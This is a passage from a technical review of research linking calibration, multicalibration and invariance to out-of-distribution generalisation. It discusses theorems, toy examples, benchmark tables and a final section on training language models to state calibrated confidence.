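A weight that depends only on the input can change how common each kind of input is, but not how often inputs of that kind are positive. It therefore covers covariate shift and misses the shifts that make a feature spurious. Wu and colleagues let $h$ depend on the label too, and for each domain $e$ they use the density ratio

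$$h_e(x,y)=\frac{p_e(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)},$$

where $S$ is the pooled data. In the Two-Bit problem, the ratio for the domain where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time is $0.90/0.85\approx1.06$ for images whose colour agrees and $0.10/0.15\approx0.67$ for the rest. These weights turn the pooled data into that domain's data, and nobody could compute them from the image alone. With $p(v)$ for the share of examples that get output $v$,

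$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[h_e(X,Y)(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v\bigr]=\frac{p_e(v)}{p_S(v)}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid f(X)=v]-v\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is zero exactly when $f$ is calibrated in domain $e$ at output $v$. Multicalibration with one density ratio per domain is therefore the same as multi-domain calibration.

Real classifiers satisfy the condition only approximately. Wu and colleagues measure the multicalibration error by squaring the left-hand side and averaging over the outputs. They call a predictor $\alpha$-approximately invariant if, in every domain, no relabelling of its outputs would lower its squared error by more than $\alpha$, even a relabelling made for that domain. Their theorem, in the case where the representation is the output itself, has two directions:

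- A multicalibration error of at most $\alpha$ implies $2\sqrt{\alpha}$-approximate invariance.
- An $\alpha$-approximately invariant predictor has a multicalibration error of at most $\sqrt{\alpha/D}$, where $D$ is the smallest domain's share of the data.

The equivalence between multicalibration and invariance is only informative when calibration is very nearly exact. With ten domains of equal size, a predictor that is invariant to within 0.0001 is guaranteed a multicalibration error of at most 0.032. Converting that bound back guarantees invariance only to within 0.36, which is worthless because always answering 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25. These are worst-case bounds and are probably loose.

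The theorem also limits how much accuracy one can infer. For every domain $e$ whose density ratio is in the family,

$$R^e(f)\le\inf_g R^e(g\circ f)+2\sqrt{\alpha}.$$

This bound compares $f$ only with predictors computed from $f$'s own output. In the Two-Bit problem, the shape classifier is more accurate than the constant 0.5, but the constant still satisfies the bound with $\alpha=0$ because relabelling a constant gives another constant.

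Wu and colleagues prove a stronger result under covariate shift. If the family of weights is rich enough and the multicalibration error is at most $\gamma^6/(256m^2)$, where $m$ is the number of different outputs, the predictor's squared error in every target domain is within $3\gamma$ of the best that any predictor could achieve. With ten outputs and $\gamma=0.01$, the multicalibration error can be at most about $4\times10^{-17}$, which is too small for any dataset to confirm.

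Another of their results shows that calibration can transfer to a test domain that is not a mixture of the training domains. For a given predictor, the functions $h$ that satisfy the multicalibration condition form a linear space, so any linear combination of them also satisfies it, even with negative coefficients. In the Two-Bit problem, the test domain's distribution is $-7$ times that of the 90% domain plus 8 times that of the 80% domain, since $-7\times0.9+8\times0.8=0.1$. A classifier exactly calibrated in both training domains is therefore calibrated at test too. Small calibration errors are multiplied by the same factors. If an output is equally common in all three domains, and the true rate is 0.01 above the output in one training domain and 0.01 below it in the other, the gap at test is 0.15.

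Excluding the constant requires adding grouping functions that enforce accuracy. Wu and colleagues show that these compete with the functions that enforce invariance. As more features enter the representation, the number of accuracy functions increases and the number of invariance functions falls. Calibration on the training domains alone doesn't determine how to balance the two.

### Training for multicalibration

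Wu and colleagues also turn the condition into a training algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, which works as follows.

1. Take a trained model, for instance an ERM model, and round its outputs to a limited number of values.
2. Collect the examples that share an output value. Within each such group, fit the labels by linear regression on the probabilities that an example came from each domain. A separate classifier estimates these probabilities from the input and the label together.
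3. Use the fitted values as pseudolabels in place of the true labels.
4. Train the model to predict the pseudolabels from the input alone.
5. Repeat until the advantage of the pseudolabels over the model's own outputs, in squared error on the true labels, stops shrinking.

If the domain probabilities barely improve the fit within any group, examples with the same output have nearly the same average label in every domain. Wu and colleagues prove that a small enough final advantage guarantees approximate multicalibration.

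They describe the algorithm as post-processing, but step 4 retrains the model on the inputs, so unlike post-hoc recalibration, it can change which features the model uses. They prove that, for Gaussian data, repeated rounds starting from the best predictor on all features converge to the best predictor on a chosen subset, provided that the grouping functions suit that subset. Pursuing multicalibration here removes the model's dependence on the other features, which favours the causal view, although the choice of grouping functions determines which features the model stops using.

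All the experiments are regression tasks. One dataset, ACSIncome, is used to predict a person's income from US census data, with occupations as domains. Another, PovertyMap, is used to predict a poverty index from satellite images, with urban and rural areas as domains and new countries at test. The scores below are for settings chosen on data from the training domains. The income column gives the root mean squared error, and the poverty column gives the correlation between predicted and true values in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower.

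| Method | Income: error (lower is better) | Poverty: correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 | 0.48 |
| IRM | 0.466 | 0.38 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 | 0.46 |
| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| ERM trained on the target distribution | 0.332 | 0.71 |

On income, MC-Pseudolabel closes more than a third of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the target distribution. On poverty, its lead over ERM is much smaller than the spread between repetitions (about 0.07). When settings are chosen using test data, CLOvE also reaches 0.51 on poverty, the same as MC-Pseudolabel.

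A third dataset, on the power consumption of a merchant ship, has no domain labels, so MC-Pseudolabel treats the examples that an ordinary model predicts badly as a hidden subgroup. Its error was 1.61, against 1.92 for ERM and 1.69 for the best competing methods, with a spread of about 0.2. In a synthetic problem with nine causal features and one spurious feature whose effect reverses at test, MC-Pseudolabel, without any tuning, roughly matched the best tuned setting of each competing method.

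These results count against the idea that calibration adds something beyond invariance. Wu and colleagues note that with domain labels, their grouping functions recover IRM's objective exactly, and CLOvE's penalty is zero only for calibrated, hence invariant, predictors. All three methods search for an accurate predictor among the invariant ones, yet their errors on income range from 0.428 to 0.466, most likely because some ways of searching work better than others.

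### ECE as a gauge of invariance

If calibration measures invariance, researchers can use it to check methods that were designed for invariance. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, do this for six training methods. Besides ERM and IRMv1, they test four variants of IRM:

- IB-IRM adds a penalty on the variance of the features, which is meant to discard surplus information (an "information bottleneck").
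- BIRM averages the IRMv1 penalty over random perturbations of the network's parameters.
- IRM Game trains a separate classifier for each domain and averages them.
- PAIR balances the ordinary loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the variation of the loss between domains.

They measure invariance by the variance of the ECE across domains. In each bin, they replace the expected label given the output with the accuracy, and subtract the average confidence. They then assume that networks are overconfident in every bin, which lets them replace the difference with its absolute value. The average of these absolute values over bins is the ECE, so invariance means that every domain has the same ECE.

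The table shows accuracy in the unseen domain (per cent), followed by the variance of the ECE (squared percentage points). RMNIST contains rotated digits, PACS contains images in four artistic styles, and VLCS contains photographs from four collections.

| Method | RMNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.3 / 2.2 | 73.8 / 19.9 | 70.0 / 18.0 | 77.4 / 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 89.7 / 3.6 | 76.9 / 23.6 | 67.7 / 66.0 | 78.1 / 31.1 |
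| IB-IRM | 85.4 / 0.2 | 75.5 / 22.1 | 69.5 / 5.8 | 76.8 / 9.4 |
| BIRM | 87.6 / 1.9 | 67.2 / 45.8 | 70.2 / 12.8 | 75.0 / 20.2 |
| IRM Game | 87.8 / 4.4 | 72.7 / 16.7 | 69.5 / 6.5 | 76.7 / 9.2 |
| PAIR | 82.7 / 11.2 | 76.0 / 6.2 | 67.9 / 33.5 | 75.5 / 17.0 |

Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that IB-IRM comes closest to the invariance that IRM aims for, and say it has the lowest average variance. However, the rows in their table give a slightly lower average for IRM Game. Each figure comes from three runs, and the spread is sometimes nearly as large as the variance (ERM's variance of 19.9 on PACS has a spread of 17.4).

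The table can't show whether consistent calibration predicts OOD accuracy. Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training once accuracy on held-out training-domain data reached a threshold, and chose the threshold so that the methods would differ as little as possible in test accuracy. This makes the comparison of calibration fairer, but removes most of the variation in accuracy that calibration might have explained. In the table, IRMv1 has both the highest average accuracy and the largest variance.

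The fourth dataset is Colored MNIST, where they chose settings by test accuracy. Increasing the weight $\lambda$ of the IRMv1 penalty lowered the ECE in the test domain. This could be a by-product of the invariance that IRMv1 is designed to produce, as the measurement view predicts, but the penalty also acts on confidence directly. An overconfident network could lower its loss by scaling its outputs down, and the penalty is zero only when no small rescaling would lower the loss, whatever features the network uses. The benefit also didn't carry over to the other three datasets, where IRMv1's average test ECE was 13.8%, against 10.2% for ERM. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that the information bottleneck improves calibration partly by preventing overfitting, which would make it a shared cause.

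A deeper problem with their gauge is that equal ECE does not imply equal calibration curves. In the two-hospital example, the gap at 0.9 is the same size in both hospitals but in opposite directions. If every patient got this output, both hospitals would have the same ECE, and its variance would be zero. The assumption of overconfidence excludes this case, because the classifier is underconfident in the second hospital, but it does not exclude the following cases, in which the classifier outputs only 0.6 and 0.9 in each hospital.

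| | Share given 0.9 | True rate at 0.6 | True rate at 0.9 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Hospital B | 50% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Hospital C | 10% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Hospital D | 90% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

Hospitals A and B have the same ECE, although the classifier is not invariant between them. The classifier is perfectly invariant between C and D, but their ECEs differ sixfold because its outputs occur at different frequencies in the two hospitals. Comparing the true rates bin by bin would give the right answer about invariance for both pairs.

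The variance of ECE across domains is a sound measure of invariance when the ECE is close to zero in every domain, because the classifier is then nearly calibrated in each and therefore nearly invariant. Yoshida and Naganuma report that the ECE was rarely equal across domains except where it was low, and infer that invariance and cross-domain calibration are equivalent in practice. But the evidence for invariance in those cases comes mainly from the low ECE, and its small variance adds little.

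### Other kinds of invariance

Calibration is also only one of several conditions that people call invariance. Three of them concern the output, the label and the domain:

$$f(X)\perp E,\qquad f(X)\perp E\mid Y,\qquad Y\perp E\mid f(X).$$

The first requires the output distributions to match. The second requires them to match separately among ill patients and among healthy patients. The third is calibration up to a relabelling.

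In the Two-Bit problem, one can check all three by hand. Each row of the table compares two domains. The first classifier uses only colour, and the other two use only shape.

| Classifier and shift | Share with the high output | Share with the high output among positives | Share positive given the high output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only; colour agrees 90%, then 80% | 50%, 50% | 90%, 80% | 0.90, 0.80 |
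| Shape only; the label determines the shape, and positive labels rise from 50% to 80% | 50%, 65% | 75%, 75% | 0.75, 0.92 |
| Shape only; the shape determines the label, and positive shapes rise from 50% to 80% | 50%, 80% | 75%, 92% | 0.75, 0.75 |

Requiring equal overall shares gives the wrong result in every row, because it accepts the colour classifier and rejects both shape classifiers. The other two conditions reject the colour classifier. For the shape classifiers, the right condition depends on whether the label produces the feature or the feature produces the label.

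Veitch and colleagues prove a general version of this, with a spurious attribute $Z$, such as a film's genre, in place of the domain. When the label produces the input, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes the text, a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$. When the input produces the label, as when a review's text earns it votes for being helpful, the predictor must satisfy $f(X)\perp Z$ if a common cause links $Z$ to the label. If selection into the dataset links them instead, it must satisfy $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$, provided that $Z$ has no real bearing on the label.

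Enforcing the wrong condition can harm a model. Veitch and colleagues trained language models on Amazon reviews in which they had altered common words, such as "the", to carry information about $Z$. In this data, the label produces the text. With a penalty for violating $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$, as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels flipped when they changed the altered words. With a penalty for violating $f(X)\perp Z$, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and accuracy fell greatly. On unaltered reviews where the label also produced the text, this second penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

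Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, explain why the condition given the label protects against shifts in this setting. The overall loss is a weighted average of the losses in four groups, for example women and men with and without pneumonia. If the output is independent of sex given the diagnosis, women and men with the same diagnosis have the same average loss. Changing the proportion of women among the ill or the healthy then leaves the overall loss unchanged, as long as the share of ill patients stays fixed. They tested this on chest X-rays, using training data in which 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. An ordinary network performed best on data of that kind and deteriorated quickly as the proportions changed.

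*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that calibration by group is equivalent to counterfactual invariance when people enter the dataset because of their group and the features that produce the label. Their example is a bank that has repayment data only for people who chose to borrow from it. Anthis and Veitch also built predictors that ignore a simulated group attribute in census data, and compared how often positive predictions were correct in the two groups. With this kind of selection, the rates differed by 0.004. They differed by 0.22 when selection depended on the label, and by 0.82 when the labels of one group contained errors. A predictor that doesn't depend on the attribute can therefore look badly calibrated across groups.

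The equivalence also assumes that no effects cancel exactly. Without this assumption, *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independence conditions bounds how often the output would change with the attribute. For example, let $Z$ and $U$ be two fair coins, and let the output be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The output is independent of $Z$, but flipping $Z$ to its other side always changes the output.

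Another candidate is to match the distribution of losses on individual examples, as in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023). This gives the right answer in all three rows of the table above, but only because shape is equally reliable for positive and negative labels there.

### When the share of positives changes

The middle row of that table is the most serious problem for calibration as a measure of spurious dependence. Statisticians call this label shift. The share of positive labels changes, but positive cases look the same as before, and so do negative ones. The shape classifier outputs 0.75 for a positive shape, which is correct when half the labels are positive. When 80% are, the true probability is

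$$\frac{0.8\times0.75}{0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.25}=\frac{0.60}{0.65}\approx0.92 .$$

For a negative shape the classifier outputs 0.25 and the truth is 0.57. The classifier ignores colour entirely and is still right 75% of the time, but it fails the calibration test in the new domain. (Its decisions are no longer the best available, since always answering "positive" would be right 80% of the time.)

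The choice of bins determines whether the ECE detects this failure. Binning by output separates 0.25 from 0.75 and gives an ECE of 0.225. Binning by confidence puts every example in the same bin, because they all have a confidence of 0.75. In that bin 75% of predictions are correct, so the ECE is zero. The excess of positives makes more predictions correct among the high outputs and fewer correct among the low ones, and the two effects cancel.

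Wald and colleagues exclude label shift of this kind, because their causal graph has no arrow from the domain to the label. That assumption is less plausible for diagnosing disease from an image, where the disease produces the features and its prevalence varies for reasons the image doesn't show.

A developer who knows the new share of positives can correct for it. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of a positive label by four, so a predicted probability of 0.75 becomes 0.92 and 0.25 becomes 0.57. But the correction differs between domains, so no single relabelling can calibrate the classifier in all of them. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, recommend combining invariance given the label with this kind of correction. They also prove that under label shift, if the classes have linearly independent feature distributions, no representation's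 distribution can match across both domains both overall and given the label.

A calibration penalty can do harm here. Suppose 50% of patients are ill in one training hospital and 80% in another. The shape classifier cannot be calibrated in both, so the penalty counts against it. A second classifier that also reads a mark identifying the hospital can output 0.75 for a positive shape in the first hospital and 0.92 in the second, and be calibrated in both. The penalty therefore favours the second classifier, but its probabilities will be wrong in a third hospital that uses one of the same marks and has a different share of ill patients.

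## The view that calibration and robustness share a common cause

Calibration and OOD accuracy may also rise together because something else improves both. Suppose a network memorises many of the hospital images it was trained on. It becomes overconfident, which raises its calibration error, and what it memorised doesn't help it classify images from a new hospital, which lowers its accuracy there. A network that memorised less would be better calibrated and more accurate at the new hospital, even if calibration had no influence on accuracy.

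A common cause must improve both calibration in the training domains and accuracy in unseen ones. The main candidates are low loss, large-scale pretraining, and training settings such as the learning rate. For most of them, the evidence for one effect is much stronger than the evidence for the other.

### Calibration as a by-product of low loss

Ordinary training has no calibration term, but it can still produce calibration in every group. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove this for groups of people, such as men and women, and the mathematics is the same for domains. Their benchmark is the best predictor that knows both the features and the domain,

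$$f^B(x,e)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\,E=e].$$

Let $L^*$ be the loss of this benchmark and $L(f)$ the loss of the classifier in question. For squared loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X),E]\bigr|\ \le\ 4\sqrt{L(f)-L^*}.$$

The left-hand side is the average gap between an output and the true rate in the example's own domain, so it is zero exactly when the classifier has multi-domain calibration. The difference $L(f)-L^*$ is the excess loss. To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.05, the excess loss has to be below about 0.00016. This threshold is so small because of the square root, which in general can't be removed. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt construct problems in which $n$ training examples reduce the excess loss to order $1/n$, while the gap stays at order $1/\sqrt n$.

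Excess loss has three sources: too little data, too simple a model, and features that don't identify the domain when the domain matters. The theorem therefore implies calibration in every domain if the data are plentiful, the model is flexible and the features nearly identify the domain.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt also tested the idea on census records of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They sorted people into ten bands by score and compared the share of high earners in each band by gender and by race. The confidence intervals for the groups overlapped in every band, even when group membership was not an input to the model. More training examples and more features each lowered the loss and the differences between groups. Stronger regularisation raised both, presumably because the model was already too simple.

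The Two-Bit problem shows how little this by-product can help in a new domain. The table compares the classifier that ERM learns from unlimited pooled data with one that uses only shape.

| Classifier | Excess loss | Bound on the gap | Actual gap in training domains | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on both bits | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 10% |
| Shape only | 0.081 | 1.14 | 0 | 75% |

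Without any calibration penalty, ERM comes within four percentage points of multi-domain calibration but still fails at test. The shape classifier is perfectly calibrated even though its excess loss is too high for the theorem to guarantee anything about it. Low loss is a cause of calibration here, but because it comes from using colour, it is also the cause of the failure at test.

### When a proper loss yields calibration

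Most networks are far from the best possible predictor, so a bound based on excess loss rarely applies to them. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) use a weaker condition instead. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the predictor outputs the true probability. Squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, are both proper.

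The condition concerns how much one could still gain by adjusting the finished model's outputs. Replace each output $v$ by $v+\eta(v)$, where $\eta$ is a function that never changes faster than $v$ itself. The post-processing gap, $\mathrm{pGap}(f)$, is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that any such adjustment achieves. Błasiok and colleagues compare it with the smooth calibration error,

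$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,\eta(f(X))\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ obeys the same limit on its slope and stays between $-1$ and $1$. This measure avoids the ECE's sudden jumps at the edges of bins. Their theorem is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\ \le\ \mathrm{pGap}(f)\ \le\ 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

The left half has a short proof. Suppose the expectation above equals $\beta$ for some $\eta$. Shifting every output $v$ by $\beta\eta(v)$ then changes the squared loss by $-2\beta^2+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(f(X))^2]$, which is at most $-\beta^2$. Clipping the shifted outputs to the range from 0 to 1 never increases the loss. A simple adjustment to a miscalibrated model's outputs can therefore always reduce its squared loss.

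A deep network can make this kind of adjustment with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one has probably made it already. Logistic regression often can't, as Błasiok and colleagues show with a single feature spread evenly between $-3$ and 1 for negative cases and between $-1$ and 3 for positive ones. The true probability of a positive case jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. A logistic curve is too smooth to follow these jumps, so the fitted model is badly miscalibrated even though its loss is proper.

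The theorem concerns the loss on new data, so overfitting matters. Błasiok and colleagues note that earlier image classifiers interpolated small datasets, so their training loss was a poor predictor of their loss on new images. Current models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal, which would explain why many of them are better calibrated. This is good theoretical support for half of the common-cause view, namely that less overfitting should improve calibration on the training distribution.

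But the guarantee covers only one distribution at a time. For patients in the two hospitals whose output is 0.9, no single change to that output would lower the pooled loss, so the pooled post-processing gap is zero. Changing the output to 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in the other would lower the squared loss by 0.0025 in each, but a function of the output alone has to give both hospitals the same value.

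### Large networks and multicalibration

A second theorem covers many groups at once. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, study approximate multicalibration. Their grouping functions $c$, called "auditors", take an input and the model's output and return a number between $-1$ and $1$. The model passes if

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(X,f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\bigr]\bigr|\le\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$$

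for every auditor that a neural network with $k$ nodes can compute. The theorem states that for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes $n$, every network with $n$ nodes passes if its squared loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for that size.

To see why, suppose a network fails. If we add to its output a suitable multiple of the auditor it fails on, the loss falls by more than $\alpha+\varepsilon$, and the corrected network is only slightly larger than the original. So either the original's loss was more than $\varepsilon$ above the best achievable at its size, or the best achievable loss drops by more than $\alpha$ when the size increases by roughly $k$. Such drops are rare because the best loss starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0.

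With auditors of 100 nodes and $\alpha=0.01$, a loss-optimal network passes the audit to within 0.1 at all but at most 10,200 sizes. The result applies to the best network of a given size on the true distribution. Błasiok and colleagues stress that it does not cover particular training algorithms or the number of examples needed, and they warn against reading it as a guarantee that optimisation produces fairness without further work.

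An auditor doesn't receive the label or the domain, so, like weights that depend only on the input, it can miss the shifts that make a feature spurious. In the Two-Bit problem, the ERM classifier passes every auditor but is miscalibrated in both training domains. If the images show which hospital they came from, an auditor can check calibration at that hospital, but a network may pass the check by recognising the hospital.

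Low loss is therefore a well-supported cause of calibration, sometimes even across domains. The best evidence on whether it also causes OOD accuracy comes from large comparisons of trained networks.

### Pretraining and model size

Developers build most image classifiers today by taking a network already trained on a large general collection of images and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own task. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, fine-tuned 100 such networks, with 3 million to 600 million parameters, on five datasets. Four contain everyday images in different styles or from different collections, and the fifth, Camelyon17, contains tissue slides from five hospitals. They kept one domain in each dataset for testing.

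Larger networks and networks pretrained on more images generally had higher accuracy and lower ECE in the unseen domain. On PACS, error and ECE both fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Network size and pretraining also improved accuracy far more than special training methods did. On OfficeHome, ERM with a standard network reached 62.7% accuracy, the best special method reached 64.7% with the same network, and ERM with a large pretrained network reached 87.4%.

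Pretraining is thus a strong candidate for a common cause of calibration and OOD generalisation. Naganuma and colleagues also infer that larger models are less overconfident, which "in turn promotes OOD generalization". Their experiments vary the pretrained network but never calibration alone, so they support the claim that pretraining affects both outcomes but don't test whether either outcome affects the other.

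The correlation is also partly arithmetical, because it uses the ECE measured in the test domain. The ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Suppose two networks have an average confidence of 95% in a new domain. If one is right 70% of the time, its ECE is at least 0.25. If the other is right 90% of the time and is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is 0.05. The second network is better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Multi-domain calibration concerns the training domains, where this comparison doesn't arise.

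Some changes separated accuracy from calibration:

- Weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps a network's parameters small, improved the ECE but lowered OOD accuracy on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. On VLCS, whose domains are all photographs, it improved both. The effect on the ECE is uncertain, since Naganuma and colleagues also describe the same calibration results as showing no clear trend.
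- For one family of networks, EfficientNets, data augmentation and extra unlabelled images in pretraining improved accuracy but did not always improve the ECE.
- Among three versions of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, calibration worsened as the image-processing part grew. Naganuma and colleagues used these models without fine-tuning.

A general improvement in model quality would not produce these exceptions. Each training choice seems to have its own effects on accuracy and calibration, and model size and pretraining data happen to change both in the same direction.

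### Adjusting for in-distribution accuracy

If networks differ mainly in overall quality, a simple check is to compare networks with the same in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new examples from the training domain. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures, using 36 datasets arranged into 172 pairs of training and test distributions.

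For each pair, they ranked the networks by a measure such as the ECE and by OOD accuracy, computed the correlation between the two rankings, and averaged the correlations over the tasks. Of the measures taken on the training distribution, accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy. Calibration on the training distribution was correlated with accuracy there but did not predict OOD accuracy. It didn't predict OOD calibration well either, and of all the measures, calibration carried over least from the training distribution to the test distribution.

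They then fitted a line that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, and correlated each measure with the variation the line left unexplained. After this adjustment, the other measures on the training distribution, including calibration, added little. A factor analysis, which explains many measurements with a few hidden quantities, gave a similar result. One factor accounted for most of the variation in accuracy and log-likelihood, and a separate factor corresponded almost entirely to the ECE.

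These results weaken the common-cause view as well as the causal one. If overall quality improved both calibration and OOD accuracy, calibration should predict OOD accuracy before the adjustment but not after it. In the data of Wenzel and colleagues, calibration on the training distribution had little predictive value even before the adjustment. Their networks may have been too similar to show the effect, since they were all pretrained on ImageNet collections. Naganuma and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately varied size and pretraining data.

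Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Calibration had a strong positive correlation with OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals, and a strong negative one on a collection of satellite images. Wenzel and colleagues also measured calibration in other domains that supplied no training data. Its correlation with error in the final test domain had opposite signs on DomainNet and OfficeHome. They present this as contrary to the findings of Wald and colleagues, but it is only an indirect test, because they trained each network on a single domain and did not require it to be calibrated in several.

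They found no pair among the 172 in which higher in-distribution accuracy systematically went with lower OOD accuracy. But when Yoshida and Naganuma plotted the two accuracies for several variants of IRM on Colored MNIST, one fell as the other rose. Overall quality therefore can't explain differences in OOD accuracy on Colored MNIST, though it may on ordinary image collections.

### Large learning rates

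The choice of learning rate can also directly reduce a network's dependence on spurious features. The learning rate sets how much training changes the parameters after each batch of examples. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on datasets with a known spurious feature. In one of these, Double MNIST, each image contains two digits side by side. The left digit determines the label, while the brighter right digit matches the label in 97.5% of training images but doesn't help predict it in test images.

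Networks trained with large learning rates were more accurate at test time and relied more on the left digit. The effect held across several architectures and datasets. Barsbey and colleagues attribute it to the few training images in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. With a large learning rate, the network makes confident mistakes on these images. Under cross-entropy, an example changes the network's output in proportion to the error in the predicted probability, so a wrong answer at 99% confidence has a larger effect than one at 60%. A few such images can therefore outweigh many easy ones.

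This is good evidence that the learning rate affects robustness, but the study measures accuracy, compressibility and feature use, so it doesn't show how the learning rate affects calibration. A calibration penalty might even interfere with the mechanism. If confident mistakes during training help a network abandon a spurious feature, suppressing overconfidence from the start might slow this down.

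### A bound shared by both errors

A common cause can also take the form of a theorem in which the same terms limit both errors. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) derives bounds of this kind for OOD calibration error and OOD classification error. In outline,

$$\text{OOD calibration error}\le U,\qquad \text{OOD classification error}+\text{sharpness}\le U+\text{constant}.$$

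The quantity $U$ contains the error on the training distribution and a measure of the distance between the training and test distributions. Developers can't compute that distance without test data, so the paper replaces it with a term that depends on the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the normalised inputs. This value is close to zero when some combination of the input features hardly varies, for instance when two features are nearly identical. The replacement assumes that calibration error is always higher on the test distribution than on the training distribution.

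The two bounds look alike because of an identity for squared error. Write $c(X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]$ for the true rate among inputs with the same output, and measure sharpness by the average of $c(X)^2$. Then for labels 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[c^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-c)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The first term on the right is a calibration error. The second is the share of positive labels, which is at most 1, so any upper bound on calibration error gives an upper bound on squared error plus sharpness.

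A bound on the sum of squared error and sharpness is much weaker than a bound on the error alone. In the test domain of the Two-Bit problem, the shape classifier has a squared error of 0.1875 and a sharpness of 0.3125. A classifier that always predicts 0.5 has 0.25 for each. Both classifiers have a sum of 0.5 and a calibration error of zero, so the bound can't distinguish the useful classifier from the useless one.

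Even two separate bounds with the same right-hand side would not establish a causal link. If both errors must stay below 0.3, one model can have a calibration error of 0.05 and a classification error of 0.25, and another can have the reverse. Lowering the limit to 0.28 would not force either model to change. If both errors did fall whenever $U$ fell, this would be evidence for the common-cause view that the terms in $U$ affect both of them.

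### Language models

There is theoretical reason to expect language models to become calibrated as a by-product of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the result on proper losses from two classes to many, and shows that a model whose loss is, in a suitable sense, close to optimal is also close to calibrated. It uses this theory to study how models trained on tokens become calibrated about the meaning of their answers.

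Later stages of training can make calibration and accuracy diverge. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems and state their probability of being right, once before reasoning and again after answering. The models earn a reward for correct answers and further rewards for probabilities close to the truth. The comparison model earns a reward only for correct answers (and for the right format). The table gives results for the larger model, with ECE computed from the probability stated after answering. Only the first test set resembles the training problems.

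| Test set | Before reward training: ECE / accuracy | Reward for correctness only: ECE / accuracy | CALIBER: ECE / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (mathematics) | 0.137 / 75.1% | 0.162 / 83.3% | 0.022 / 81.7% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.248 / 54.0% | 0.400 / 59.9% | 0.025 / 58.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.298 / 52.6% | 0.418 / 57.4% | 0.111 / 57.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.887 / 3.6% | 0.942 / 5.1% | 0.399 / 4.9% |

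Accuracy did not rise and fall with calibration. Rewarding correctness raised accuracy on every test set but made calibration worse. Adding the calibration rewards then cut the ECE by more than half on every test set, while accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Results for the smaller model were similar, and adding the calibration rewards changed its accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

This agrees with the theory of proper losses. A reward for correct answers gives the model no reason to state an honest probability, whereas CALIBER's squared-error reward is proper. Better calibration can also accompany a large loss of accuracy. RLCR, a competing method that rewards only correctness and a probability stated after the answer, reduced the larger model's ECE on GPQA to 0.130, but accuracy was 42.8%, about 17 points below that of the model with no calibration reward.

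A low ECE is not always informative here either. Another method, CoCA-lite, reached an ECE of 0.023 on the mathematics problems with the larger model, but a correct answer had only a 51% chance of receiving a higher probability than an incorrect one. Finlay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model's confidence was nearly constant.

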